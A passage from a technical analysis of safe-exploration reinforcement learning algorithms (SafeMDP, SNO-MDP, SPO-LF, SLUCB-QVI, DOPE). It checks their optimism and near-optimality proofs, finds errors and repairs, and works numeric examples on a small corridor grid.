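Here $\Gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide, written $\gamma_t$ in the formulas for SafeMDP. Wachi and Sui use the same $\alpha_t$ but print the interval with $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ standard deviations, which is narrower whenever $\alpha_t$ is above 1. With $B = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, $\Gamma_{t-1} = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the cited theorem gives an interval of 6.3 standard deviations on each side, and the printed formula gives 2.5. The theorem doesn't show that the narrower intervals hold. Their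 pseudocode computes $U$ without the square root, in agreement with Chowdhury and Gopalan, so the square root in the printed interval may be a notation error.

### Comparing two maxima

$J$ and $V^*$ are both maxima, and they may be attained at different next states, so one can't simply subtract one equation from the other. A small lemma gets around this. For any two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ on the same finite set,

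$$\max_x f_1(x) - \max_x f_2(x) \;\ge\; \min_x \left[ f_1(x) - f_2(x) \right]$$

To prove it, let $x_2$ be a point where $f_2$ is largest. Then

$$\max_x f_1(x) \ge f_1(x_2) = f_2(x_2) + \left[ f_1(x_2) - f_2(x_2) \right] \ge \max_x f_2(x) + \min_x \left[ f_1(x) - f_2(x) \right]$$

Suppose $f_1$ takes the values 3 and 5 at two points, and $f_2$ takes the values 4 and 1 at the same points. The difference of the maxima is $5 - 4 = 1$, and the smallest pointwise difference is $3 - 4 = -1$.

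The two functions must have the same domain. If $f_2$ also had the value 9 at a third point, where $f_1$ was undefined, the difference of the maxima would be −4 and the inequality would fail. The inequality fails in the same way when the optimal policy uses a state that the agent hasn't certified.

### From one step to the whole horizon

Take any state $s$ in the reference set. Because the certified set contains the reference set, restricting the maximum in $J$ to the reference set can only lower it:

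$$J(s) \ge \max_{s' \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon} \left[\, U(s') + \gamma J(s') \,\right]$$

Now both maxima range over the same next states, and the lemma gives

$$J(s) - V^*(s) \ge \min_{s' \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon} \left[\, U(s') - r(s') + \gamma \left( J(s') - V^*(s') \right) \right]$$

Since the upper bounds hold, $U(s') - r(s')$ is never negative, so one can drop it. Let $m$ be the smallest value of $J - V^*$ anywhere in the reference set. The right-hand side is then at least $\gamma m$. This is true for every $s$ in the reference set, including the one where $J - V^*$ equals $m$, and therefore

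$$m \ge \gamma m$$

A negative $m$ would contradict this inequality. For example, if $m$ were −1 and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the inequality would require −1 to be at least −0.9, which is false. So $m$ is at least 0, and $J(s) \ge V^*(s)$ throughout the reference set.

Wachi and Sui finish the proof by "repeatedly applying" their version of the inequality. Applying it $k$ times gives $m \ge \gamma^k m$, and the right-hand side goes to 0 as $k$ grows. This is another form of the same argument, and both forms require $\gamma$ below 1 and finite values. With $\gamma = 1$, the inequality is just $m \ge m$, which is true for every $m$.

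Their version also contains an indicator $I(s')$, which is 1 if $s'$ is in the reference set and 0 otherwise. They take the maximum over all actions and multiply each term by $I(s')$, so an action that leads out of the reference set counts as an option worth 0. This is harmless under their assumption that all rewards are positive, because some action that stays in the set is then always worth more. But if every state had a reward of −1, the best plan within the set would be worth −10, and the maximum would be 0 instead. The indicator also adds zeros to the minimum, so the inequality becomes $m \ge \gamma \min(0, m)$, which still excludes a negative $m$. Restricting both maxima to the reference set, as above, leads to the same result without any assumption about the sign of the rewards.

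There is a shorter proof, which appears in compressed form in Murali and colleagues. $J(s)$ is the best value that any plan inside the certified set could have if the rewards were $U$. If the certified set contains the reference set, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is one of these plans, so

$$J(s) \ge V_U^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V^{\pi^*}(s) = V^*(s)$$

where $V_U^{\pi^*}$ is the value of $\pi^*$ under the rewards $U$. This proof needs the two premises only along the path of the optimal policy. From cell 2 in the corridor, that path goes to cell 3 and then to cell 4, so an upper bound for cell 1 that was too low wouldn't matter. The agent doesn't know the optimal path in advance, though, and in practice it needs upper bounds that hold everywhere.

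With a limited number of steps, the proof works by backward induction, starting from the last step. Let $J_k$ and $V_k$ be the optimistic and optimal values with $k$ steps left, so that $J_0 = V_0 = 0$. If $J_{k-1} \ge V_{k-1}$ throughout the reference set, the same use of the lemma gives

$$J_k(s) - V_k(s) \ge \min_{s' \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon} \left[\, U(s') - r(s') \,\right] + \gamma \min_{s' \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon} \left[\, J_{k-1}(s') - V_{k-1}(s') \,\right] \ge 0$$

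This version also holds for $\gamma = 1$.

Value iteration that starts from a guess of zero and stops after $k$ rounds computes $J_k$, not $J$. The induction only shows that $J_k$ is at least $V_k$, so $J_k$ can be below the optimal value. If $U(4) = 0.85$, ten rounds give a value of 5.5 for cell 4, well below the optimal 8. An agent that stops early should start from a guess that is too high. Ten rounds starting from 10, the largest possible value, give 9.0, and every further round brings the result closer to $J$ from above.

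Proofs of this kind predate safe exploration. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) proves that, with high probability, the RTDP-IE algorithm never underestimates the optimal value of any action in any state. The algorithm's bonus contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the agent has to learn where its actions lead, so the bonus must cover errors about the entire future. Here the agent already knows where its actions lead, so the bonus only has to cover errors about the next reward.

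### How far the optimistic value can exceed what the agent earns

The other half of the argument bounds $J$ from above, because an agent that assigned every state a value of a million would satisfy $J \ge V^*$ but learn nothing about where to go.

Let $\pi$ be the policy that follows the optimistic plan, and let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the states it visits from $s_0$. Since the agent knows how it moves, the planned path and the real path are the same. The computed and the real value differ only in the rewards:

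$$J(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left[\, U(s_{k+1}) - r(s_{k+1}) \,\right]$$

If each upper bound on this path exceeds the true reward by at most $e$, the sum is at most $e(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = e/(1-\gamma)$. Over $H$ steps without discounting, it is at most $He$.

For example, let every upper bound in the corridor exceed the true reward by 0.05:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
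|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward $r$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Upper bound $U$ | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Optimal value $V^*$ | 6.85 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Optimistic value $J$ | 7.35 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

$J$ is too high by exactly $0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$ everywhere. The agent still loses no value, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which plan is best.

The loss comes from bonuses that differ between states. Suppose the agent knows the reward of cell 4 exactly, but its upper bound for cell 3 is 0.8 instead of the true 0.3. The two cells then look equally good. If the agent breaks the tie by staying in cell 3, it earns 3 instead of 8. The loss of 5 equals $0.5/(1-0.9)$, so no smaller bound holds in general. But the bound applies to a fixed policy. An agent that updates its estimates would measure cell 3 again at every step and soon leave.

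The error bound and the largest possible value, $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, both contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound therefore grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but as a fraction of $V_{\max}$ it stays at $e/R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $e = 0.05$, the error is at most 0.5 out of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 5 out of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, which is 5% in both cases.

### When the plan leaves the states the agent knows

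The bound so far assumes that every upper bound on the path is close to the true reward. More generally, let $\Omega$ be a set of states where this is true, and suppose the agent may leave it. Wachi and Sui handle this with an inequality they take from Strehl and Littman, known as the induced inequality. It compares the true rewards $r$ with rewards $\hat{r}$ that agree with $r$ on $\Omega$ and equal $U$ elsewhere:

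$$V^\pi_r(s) \ge V^\pi_{\hat{r}}(s) - V_{\max}\, P(A_\Omega)$$

Here $P(A_\Omega)$ is the probability that the policy ever leaves $\Omega$. A run that stays inside collects the same rewards under $r$ and $\hat{r}$, while the values of a run that leaves differ by at most $V_{\max}$ if all values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$. Averaging over runs gives the inequality. With $V_{\max} = 10$, a 5% chance of leaving produces a difference of at most 0.5. The difference is smaller if the agent leaves late. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of a run that first leaves after 20 steps differ by at most $0.9^{20} \times 10 \approx 1.2$.

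The condition that all values stay below $V_{\max}$ also applies to values computed from upper bounds. Murali and colleagues meet this condition by capping $U$ at $R_{\max}$, and $U$ remains a valid upper bound because no true reward is higher. Wachi and Sui's formula has no cap, so $U$ could exceed $R_{\max}$ in a state with few measurements.

Combining the induced inequality with the two halves of the argument gives the near-optimality theorem:

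$$V^\pi(s) \;\ge\; V^*(s) - \frac{e}{1-\gamma} - V_{\max}\,P(A_\Omega)$$

The lower bound on $V^\pi_r$ subtracts $V_{\max}P(A_\Omega)$ for replacing $r$ with $\hat{r}$ and $e/(1-\gamma)$ for replacing $\hat{r}$ with $U$. The agent's policy has value $J$ under $U$, and $J$ is at least $V^*$.

Wachi and Sui choose the certified set as $\Omega$ and bound $P(A_\Omega)$ by $\Delta^g$, the probability that the safety intervals fail. Their agent plans only over certified states and moves deterministically, so it never leaves $X^-$, and $P(A_\Omega)$ could be zero. If the safety intervals fail, the certified set may contain unsafe states or lack part of the reference set, and then the guarantee no longer holds. $\Delta^g$ should therefore reduce only the confidence in the theorem, but adding it to the loss as well still gives a valid, though weaker, bound.

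Their value for $e$ is too small by a factor of two. They assume that $U$ and $r$ differ by at most half the width of the interval, but they can differ by the full width. If the estimate is 0.50 and the interval extends 0.05 on each side, $U$ is 0.55 and the true reward can be 0.45.

### Widths at every state or only at visited ones

A more serious gap concerns how small $e$ becomes. Wachi and Sui need the reward uncertainty to be small at every certified state once exploration has ended after $t^*$ steps. Their Lemma 6 therefore gives a bound for each state:

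$$\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\;\sigma_{t^*}(s) \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{C_r\,\alpha_{t^*}\Gamma_{t^*}}{t^*}}, \qquad C_r = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_r^{-2})}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the size of the noise in the reward measurements. As proof, they cite Lemma 4 of Chowdhury and Gopalan, which bounds only a sum over the points the algorithm selected:

$$\sigma_0(x_1) + \sigma_1(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_{T-1}(x_T) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{(T+2)\,\Gamma_T}$$

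This implies that the uncertainty is small on average at the measured points, but not that it is small at a state the agent hasn't measured. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 steps in cell 1 of the corridor, with $\sigma_r = 0.1$ and a Gaussian process that treats the five cells as independent with a prior variance of 1. According to Lemma 6, the standard deviation at cell 4 should be at most 0.10, but it is still 1 because the measurements give no information about cell 4.

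Chowdhury and Gopalan need only the sum. They study a bandit problem, in which the learner can choose any point in any round, and their learner always measures the point with the highest upper bound. Its loss in a round is at most $2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$, where $\beta_t$ is the same kind of factor as $\alpha_t$. This bound depends on the uncertainty at the point the learner measures, so adding it up over the rounds gives their result.

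The proof for SafeMDP also goes from a sum to individual states, which it can do because the agent always measures the expander with the widest safety interval. As long as the certified set stays the same, the widest remaining interval can't be wider than the average of those the agent has measured. No such rule applies to reward. The agent chooses its targets by their safety intervals during exploration, and afterwards it avoids states with low upper bounds on reward. An agent that earns 0.8 per step in cell 4 has no reason to return to cell 1 if its upper bound there is 0.4, so the reward interval for cell 1 may stay wide forever.

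One can repair the theorem because only the states on the agent's path contribute to $J - V^\pi$. Call a certified state wide if its upper bound could still exceed the true reward by more than $e$. The agent follows its optimistic plan until it measures a wide state, and then computes a new plan. Let $n$ be the number of certified states and $N$ the number of measurements after which a state is no longer wide. If moves are deterministic, an agent following a fixed plan reaches every state it will ever visit within $n$ moves. So the agent either measures a wide state within $n$ moves or never meets one, in which case its plan's value is within $e/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal. It can measure wide states at most $nN$ times, so after at most $n^2 N$ moves it has a near-optimal plan.

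In the corridor, suppose the reward measurements also contain noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. With the intervals of Murali and colleagues, $\delta = 0.05$ and a bandwidth close to zero, the agent needs 260 measurements of a cell to reach $e = 0.05$. With four certified cells, the agent makes at most $16 \times 260 = 4{,}160$ moves, in addition to those for safety exploration. In Wachi and Sui's theorem, the agent must be near-optimal after $t^*$ steps. They calculate $t^*$ from the safety function alone, so it doesn't depend on how noisy the rewards are.

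The repair is a simple case of the usual PAC-MDP argument. With random moves, a plan reaches an unknown state only with some probability, so the argument has to bound how often this can happen. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) gives such a bound for $S$ states and $A$ actions, where a state-action pair becomes known after $m$ visits. There can be at most $mSA$ visits to unknown pairs. If each episode had a probability of at least $\epsilon$ of including such a visit, roughly $(mSA/\epsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ episodes would almost certainly produce more visits than that. The probability of leaving the known states therefore has to be small by then, and the induced inequality completes the argument.

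### The guarantee with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator

Murali and colleagues count the full width of the interval. Their exploration phase is meant to end when $\beta_t(s)$, the half-width, is at most $\bar\beta$ at every certified state, and they prove that the policy is then within

$$\varepsilon_V = \frac{2\bar\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

of optimal. In their experiments the bias $L\lambda$, which $\bar\beta$ has to exceed, is 0.08 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so $\varepsilon_V$ is more than $2 \times 0.08/0.01 = 16$. If rewards are at most 1, the largest possible value is 100, and the theorem allows a loss of 16% of that maximum.

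A guarantee close to 16 also requires many measurements. On their grid of 400 states, with $\sigma = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a guarantee of 20 requires 97 measurements within the bandwidth of each state, while a guarantee of 16.2 requires about 48,000.

The proof needs the current half-width $\beta_t(s)$ to be at most $\bar\beta$, because the upper bound on reward depends on it, but the stopping test doesn't quite ensure this. The agent instead checks the width of the safety interval after intersecting it with all earlier ones. For example, a state in the seed with $h = 0$ might have a safety estimate of −0.1 and a half-width of 0.3. Its interval is −0.4 to 0.2, but the agent knows the state is safe, so the intersection is 0 to 0.2. With $\bar\beta = 0.1$ the state passes the test, although its upper bound on reward may be too high by 0.6 instead of the permitted 0.2. Testing $\beta_t(s)$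 directly would fix this. It wouldn't change the limit on the number of measurements, which already comes from counting how many a state needs before $\beta_t(s)$ falls to $\bar\beta$.

The proof that $J$ is optimistic has a larger gap. Murali and colleagues cite the optimism lemma of Wachi and Sui, which requires the certified set to contain the reference set. Wachi and Sui prove this containment, but Murali and colleagues don't. They also define $V^*$ over all safe and reachable states, which can include states outside the reference set.

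The theorem is false under that definition. A counterexample is the corridor with $L$ set to 2, a valid but cautious choice, and a small bandwidth with $\bar\beta = 0.1$. The theorem bounds the loss by $0.2/0.1 = 2$. But the agent can never certify cell 4, so the most it can earn from cell 2 is 3. Cell 4 is safe and reachable, so the optimal value is 7.5 and the loss is 4.5.

The theorem holds if $V^*$ ranges only over the reference set for accuracy $2\bar\beta$, the half-widths are at most $\bar\beta$, and the certified set has stopped growing. Cell 4 is then excluded, and the optimal value from cell 2 is also 3. While the certified set is still growing, it may lack states from the reference set, so a $J$ computed over it can be lower than $V^*$ even if every upper bound on reward is correct.

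## Keeping the estimate optimistic while the certified set is too small

Suppose the agent in the corridor plans only inside the seed. Before it visits any cell, every reward could be 1, so its optimistic value $J(1)$ is 10. After one visit to each of cells 1 and 2, it knows both rewards. Its best plan is then to stay in cell 1, and $J(1)$ drops to 2.0, far below the optimal value $V^*(1)$ of 6.85. Every upper bound on reward is correct, but the estimate is too low because the plan can't use cells 3 and 4.

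An agent that acts on this value stays in cell 1 and never makes the measurements that would correct the value. Wachi and Sui saw a similar problem in SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier algorithm that pursues reward and expansion at the same time. Its agent sometimes got stuck in a local optimum when the certified set hadn't grown enough.

The agent can keep its estimate optimistic in three known ways. It can finish certifying states before it plans, plan over states it isn't allowed to enter yet, or add a larger bonus to the options it already has.

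### Certifying first and planning afterwards

Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, works in two phases. In the first, the agent certifies states as SafeMDP does. It records rewards along the way but doesn't use them to choose targets. In the second phase, the certified set stays fixed, and the agent plans inside it using upper bounds on reward. By then the certified set contains the reference set, so the general proof applies and $J \ge V^*$. The agent doesn't compute $J$ during the first phase, so it can't act on a value that is too low.

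Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is near-optimal at all but $t^*$ time steps. With the noise, accuracy and kernel from the earlier SafeMDP calculation, and with $B = 16.7$ (the smallest value that satisfies their assumption here), their formula gives a $t^*$ of about 112,000 steps for the corridor. This is far below SafeMDP's 2.5 trillion, mostly because SafeMDP's $\beta_t$ contains the term $300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$. It is about 740 million here, while Wachi and Sui's whole $\beta_t$ is about 18.

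"Near-optimal" here refers to the value from the agent's state at that time, not the value of the whole run from the first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives after 112,000 steps adds almost nothing to the initial value, so the theorem would still hold for an agent that earned almost nothing in the early steps that determine that value.

In the corridor, the first phase loses no reward, because the agent measures cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, which is also the optimal route to cell 4. The phase does lose reward when the map has safe regions with little reward. Suppose a branch of 20 flat, safe cells led off to the left of cell 1, and the agent already knew that none of them had a reward above 0.1. SNO-MDP would still certify the whole branch, which takes about 40 steps there and back. The agent could have earned 0.8 per step in cell 4 instead of at most 0.1 in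 the branch, so it gives up a total reward of about 28. Wachi and Sui reduce this loss with a test that ends the first phase early.

### Planning over states that the agent can't enter yet

The optimism proof requires only that the agent plan over a set that contains the reference set. The possible set contains it from the first round, so the agent can plan over the possible set instead of the certified set. In the corridor, the possible set starts as all five cells. After visits to cells 1 and 2, the best plan over this set is to walk to cell 3, whose reward could be 1, and stay there. This gives $J(1) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.1$, which is above 6.85. The agent remains safe if it uses the plan only to choose among certified neighbours.

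Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, build an algorithm called SPO-LF on this idea. It solves

$$J(s) = \max_{s' \in X_t^+} \left[\, U(s') + \gamma J(s') \,\right]$$

and then moves to the certified state with the highest $J$ among those it can reach in one step.

#### Why cell 5 stays attractive

An agent ordinarily corrects its optimistic value estimates by visiting the states it overrates, but this fails for a state it can neither visit nor rule out.

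Cell 5 is such a state if the possible set contains every cell that could be safe, because measurements of cell 4 can never rule it out. Its reward could be 1, so $J(4)$ stays at 10 forever, although the true optimal value is 8. This does no harm in the original corridor, because the agent waits in cell 4 for cell 5 to be certified, and cell 4 is the best place to be anyway. But if the reward of cell 4 were 0, the best safe plan would be to stay in cell 3 and earn 0.3 per step. The agent would instead move to cell 4, because $J(4) = 10$ and $J(3) = 9$, and stay there earning nothing.

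If the possible set contains only cells that the agent could still certify, cell 5 leaves the set once the agent has measured cell 4, and the problem disappears. SPO-LF instead lets the agent learn about cell 5 from a distance.

#### Learning from features

Each state $s$ has a feature vector $\phi_s$, a short list of numbers such as its slope and roughness. The agent can measure reward and safety only where it stands, but its sensors show it the features of all states within range. SPO-LF assumes that both functions follow a generalized linear model:

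$$r(s) = \mu_r(\phi_s^\top \theta_r), \qquad g(s) = \mu_g(\phi_s^\top \theta_g)$$

The agent knows the strictly increasing link functions $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ but has to learn the coefficient vectors $\theta_r$ and $\theta_g$. The link can be the identity, which gives a linear model, or the logistic function. The method needs no Lipschitz constant, so safety may change abruptly between neighbouring states as long as the features change too. In Wachi and colleagues' example, the safety of a road depends on whether another car is there.

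For a state whose features the agent has seen, the safety interval is

$$\mu_g(\phi_s^\top \tilde\theta_g) \pm \beta_g \,\|\phi_s\|_{W_t^{-1}}, \qquad \|\phi\|_{W_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top W_t^{-1} \phi}$$

where $\tilde\theta_g$ is the estimate of $\theta_g$ and $W_t$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all visits so far. The interval is narrow if the agent has visited states with similar features, and wide if it has to extrapolate. A state is safe with high probability when the lower end is at least $h$.

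To apply this to the corridor, let the slopes of the five cells be 0.4, 0.6, 1.1, 2.4 and 3.5, so that $g = 3 - \text{slope}$ gives the scores used so far. The agent can see all five slopes from cell 1. It knows that $g$ is a linear function of slope, but doesn't know the two coefficients. With $\beta_g = 0.2$, one visit to each of cells 1 and 2 determines their scores to within 0.2, as before. (The paper scales scores to lie between 0 and 1, which makes no difference here.)

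| Visits so far | Interval for cell 3 | Interval for cell 4 | Interval for cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 and 2, once each | 1.0 to 2.8 | −2.1 to 3.3 | −4.7 to 3.7 |
| Cells 1, 2 and 3, twice each | 1.8 to 2.0 | 0.1 to 1.1 | −1.3 to 0.3 |
| The same, plus cell 4 once | 1.8 to 2.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.8 to −0.2 |

Cells 1 and 2 have almost the same slope, so measuring them reveals little about steep ground. The first interval for cell 5 is therefore 21 times as wide as the one for cell 2. Measuring cells 3 and 4 narrows the interval for cell 5. After the last visit, its upper end is below 0, which rules out cell 5 even though the agent has never entered it. Once the agent knows the rewards of the other cells, $J(4)$ falls from 10 to 8.

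With the Lipschitz constant, the uncertainty about cell 5 included a fixed allowance of 1.5 that data could not reduce. Here the uncertainty keeps shrinking, so the agent eventually certifies or rules out any state it has seen, unless the state's score is exactly at the threshold.

This depends on variety in the features. If cells 1 and 2 had exactly the same slope, the agent couldn't separate the two coefficients however often it visited them, and it would never certify cell 3. The theorems exclude this case by requiring the smallest eigenvalue of $W_t$ to be large:

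$$\lambda_{\min}(W_t) \ge \frac{512\,\sigma_g^2 M_g^2}{\xi_g^4}\left(d^2 + \log\frac{1}{\delta_g}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $M_g$ bounds the second derivative of the link function, and $\xi_g$ is that function's smallest slope in the relevant range. For a linear link $M_g = 0$, so the right-hand side is zero. For a logistic link with three features, noise of 0.1, $\delta_g = 0.05$ and a coefficient vector of length 1, the agent needs more than 14,000 measurements before the safety guarantee begins. Wachi and colleagues suggest supplying initial data or keeping the agent in a large seed until the condition holds. They supply 40 samples in their logistic-link experiment.

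#### States whose features the agent hasn't seen

Outside sensor range, the agent has to allow for the most favourable features possible. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, Wachi and colleagues bound both functions by

$$0 \le g(s) \le \mu_g(\|\tilde\theta_g\|) + \beta_g\,\lambda_{\max}(W_t^{-1})$$

and likewise for $r$. They show that this upper bound is at least $h$, so every unseen state counts as possibly safe. (Their formal definition of reachability admits only states the agent has seen. Read literally, it would remove the unseen states from the possible set again, and the optimism proof needs them there.)

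The second term of the bound is missing a square root. The proof uses $\|\phi\|_{W_t^{-1}} \le \lambda_{\max}(W_t^{-1})$, but the norm is the square root of $\phi^\top W_t^{-1}\phi$, so the correct limit is $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(W_t^{-1})}$. If the largest eigenvalue is 0.01, the norm can be 0.1, ten times the printed limit. The printed limit is too small whenever this eigenvalue is below 1, which happens once the agent has a fair amount of data. The upper bound on the reward of an unseen state could then be too low, and $J$ could stop being optimistic for the states the agent most needs to investigate.

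Adding the square root repairs the bound but also changes the time needed for learning. The theorem defines $t^*$ as roughly the time by which $\lambda_{\min}(W_t)$ reaches $\beta_g/\varepsilon$, whereas the corrected proof needs it to reach $(\beta_g/\varepsilon)^2$. With $\beta_g = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this threshold rises from 20 to 400.

#### What SPO-LF guarantees

SPO-LF's safety theorem follows, as for SafeMDP, from correct intervals and moves restricted to certified states. The second theorem states that at all but $T^*$ steps, the policy's value is within

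$$\varepsilon_V = V_{\max}\,\delta_g + \beta_r \sqrt{2Hd \log\frac{t+H}{d}}$$

of optimal, where $H$ is the number of steps in the horizon and $T^*$ equals $t^*$ plus the number of states that perfect knowledge of $g$ would allow the agent to certify. The horizon has to be longer than $T^*$.

The square root adds up errors over all $H$ steps without discounting them. With $\beta_r = 0.2$, two features and $H = t = 200$, it is 13. If future rewards aren't discounted either, the largest possible value is about 200, so limiting the loss to 13 is useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible value is 10, so the theorem's limit of 13 guarantees nothing.

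Wachi and colleagues give no completeness theorem, so the certified set may never grow to include the whole reference set. They explain that SPO-LF is efficient because it explores safety only as a by-product of balancing exploration and exploitation for reward. In the corridor with the extra branch, an agent that knew the branch's rewards were low would have no reason to certify the branch.

The bound $J \ge V^*$ doesn't depend on completeness. The other half of the argument, that the agent earns almost $J$, is less secure because it requires the agent to be able to follow the plan. When the next planned state isn't certified, the agent takes the best certified alternative, which is often to stay where it is. Wachi and colleagues observed agents getting stuck in low-reward states this way and added a rule that makes a blocked agent expand the certified set. Their proof allows one time step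 for each state still to be certified. This leaves no time for walking between those states, and in a branching map the agent has to walk back from the end of each branch.

### Raising the bonus to make up for missing actions

The third repair keeps the agent's plans inside what it has certified and adds so much to the estimated values that they exceed $V^*$ anyway. The papers that take this approach measure performance by regret. The agent acts in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and regret is the total value it loses compared with the optimal safe policy:

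$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\, V^*(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \,\right]$$

Here $s_1^k$ is the first state of episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent uses in it. In the corridor, with ten-step episodes starting from cell 1 and no discounting, the optimal policy earns 6.8 and an agent confined to the seed earns 2.0. The confined agent's regret grows by 4.8 per episode and reaches 480 after 100 episodes. If regret grows only like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode goes to zero, halving each time the number of episodes quadruples. Regret also counts all the reward the agent loses while learning, which a guarantee for "all but $t^*$ steps" leaves out.

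#### How large the bonus has to be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) work out the enlargement for their algorithm SLUCB-QVI. Every action has a cost $c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, which must not exceed a threshold $\tau$ at any step. Moves can be random, and the agent doesn't know their probabilities. Costs, rewards and move probabilities are linear in the features of the state and action.

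The agent starts with one known safe action $a_0$ in every state instead of a seed. The cost of this action, $\tau_0$, is also known and is below $\tau$. The agent therefore can't get trapped, so the method needs no returnability condition. The agent certifies actions instead of states, and an action qualifies if the upper bound on its cost is at most $\tau$.

The optimal action $a^*$ may be missing from this certified set because its cost is still uncertain. Amani and colleagues assume that the agent can mix $a^*$ with $a_0$, meaning that for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, there is an action whose features are $\alpha$ times those of $a^*$ plus $1-\alpha$ times those of $a_0$. This assumption is called star-convexity. For example, a driver can press an accelerator part of the way.

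Let $b$ be the half-width of the interval for the cost of $a^*$. The true cost is at most $\tau$, the estimate can be too high by $b$, and the upper bound adds another $b$, so the upper bound is at most $\tau + 2b$. The diluted action has an upper bound of at most $(1-\alpha)\tau_0 + \alpha(\tau + 2b)$. This is no more than $\tau$ if

$$\alpha = \frac{\tau - \tau_0}{\tau - \tau_0 + 2b}$$

So the agent can always take the optimal action at this strength. If no reward is negative, the diluted action is worth at least $\alpha V^*$. Now suppose the agent multiplies its usual bonus by $\kappa$. A bonus of $b$ is enough to cover the error in the estimated value, so $(\kappa - 1)b$ remains, and the estimated value of the diluted action is at least

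$$\alpha \left[\, V^* + (\kappa - 1)\, b \,\right]$$

This has to be at least $V^*$. Substituting $\alpha$ turns the condition into $\kappa - 1 \ge 2V^*/(\tau - \tau_0)$. In an episode of $H$ steps with rewards of at most 1, $V^*$ can't exceed $H$, so it is enough to set

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{2H}{\tau - \tau_0}$$

The uncertainty $b$ cancels, so the same $\kappa$ works in every episode. When the agent knows less, it has to dilute the action more, but the bonus grows by the right amount to compensate. For example, with $H = 10$ and $\tau - \tau_0 = 0.4$, $\kappa$ is 51. If $V^* = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the agent can take two-thirds of the optimal action, worth 6.67, and the extra bonus makes up the missing 3.33.

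#### Why this needs actions that the agent can dilute

A larger bonus could also make $J$ optimistic in the corridor. If the agent treated cell 1 as having a reward of 0.685 instead of 0.2, $J(1)$ would be 6.85. But the agent would then stay in cell 1 and learn nothing about the reward of cell 3. Diluted actions avoid this because they share features with the original action $a^*$, so each time the agent takes one, it learns about the cost of $a^*$ and $\alpha$ moves closer to 1.

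Amani and colleagues illustrate the need for the assumption with two actions whose features have nothing in common. The agent knows that one is safe and keeps taking it, so it never learns that the other is also safe and earns more. However, they set the threshold at 2 although costs can't exceed 1, so the agent would know from the start that both actions are safe. The example works with a cost of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5.

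Moves on a grid are like this, since an agent can't move one-tenth of the way into cell 5. A second algorithm in the same paper, RSLUCB-QVI, dilutes by randomizing between actions and doesn't need star-convexity. It achieves the same order of regret, but it only requires the average cost of the agent's random choice to stay below $\tau$. If entering cell 5 costs 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, an agent in cell 4 may move there with 10% probability at every step. Over ten steps, it has a 65% chance of entering an unsafe state.

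#### The price of a small safety gap

The safety gap, $\tau - \tau_0$, measures how much room the known safe action leaves for trying other actions. As the gap goes to zero, $\kappa$ goes to infinity. In the corridor, the gap has an all-or-nothing effect because a seed cell needs a score at least 1.5 above the threshold to certify its neighbour. With actions that the agent can dilute, a small gap only slows learning.

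Amani and colleagues prove a bound on SLUCB-QVI's regret that, apart from constants and logarithms, is

$$H\sqrt{T} + (1+\kappa)\,\beta\,\sqrt{dHT}$$

$T = KH$ is the total number of steps the agent takes, and $\beta$ sets the size of the ordinary bonus. Without a safety constraint, $\kappa$ would be 1. With $\kappa = 51$, the second term is 26 times as large, so the agent needs about $26^2 = 676$ times as many episodes to bring that part of the average loss down to the same level.

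The full regret bound, with its constants and logarithms, is loose. With the settings of Amani and colleagues' simulation (five features, three steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a threshold of 0.5), the bound exceeds 85,000 if costs lie between 0 and 1, while the largest possible regret is 30,000. Even under the most favourable reading of the formula, the bound falls below the worst case only after more than 100,000 episodes.

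The agent also has to know the gap $\tau-\tau_0$. If it doesn't, it can first estimate $\tau_0$ by repeating the safe action, which takes between $16\log(K)/(\tau-\tau_0)^2$ and $64\log(K)/(\tau-\tau_0)^2$ rounds. For a gap of 0.1 and $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, this is at least 14,700 rounds, more than the total number of episodes.

#### Regret when the limit applies to a whole episode

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar combination for the weaker constraint on total cost. The expected cost of every episode must stay below a budget $\bar C$, even during learning. The agent knows a safe baseline policy with expected cost $\bar C_b$, but not the transition probabilities. The safety gap is now $G = \bar C - \bar C_b$.

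Their algorithm, also called DOPE, replaces the estimated cost $\hat c$ with

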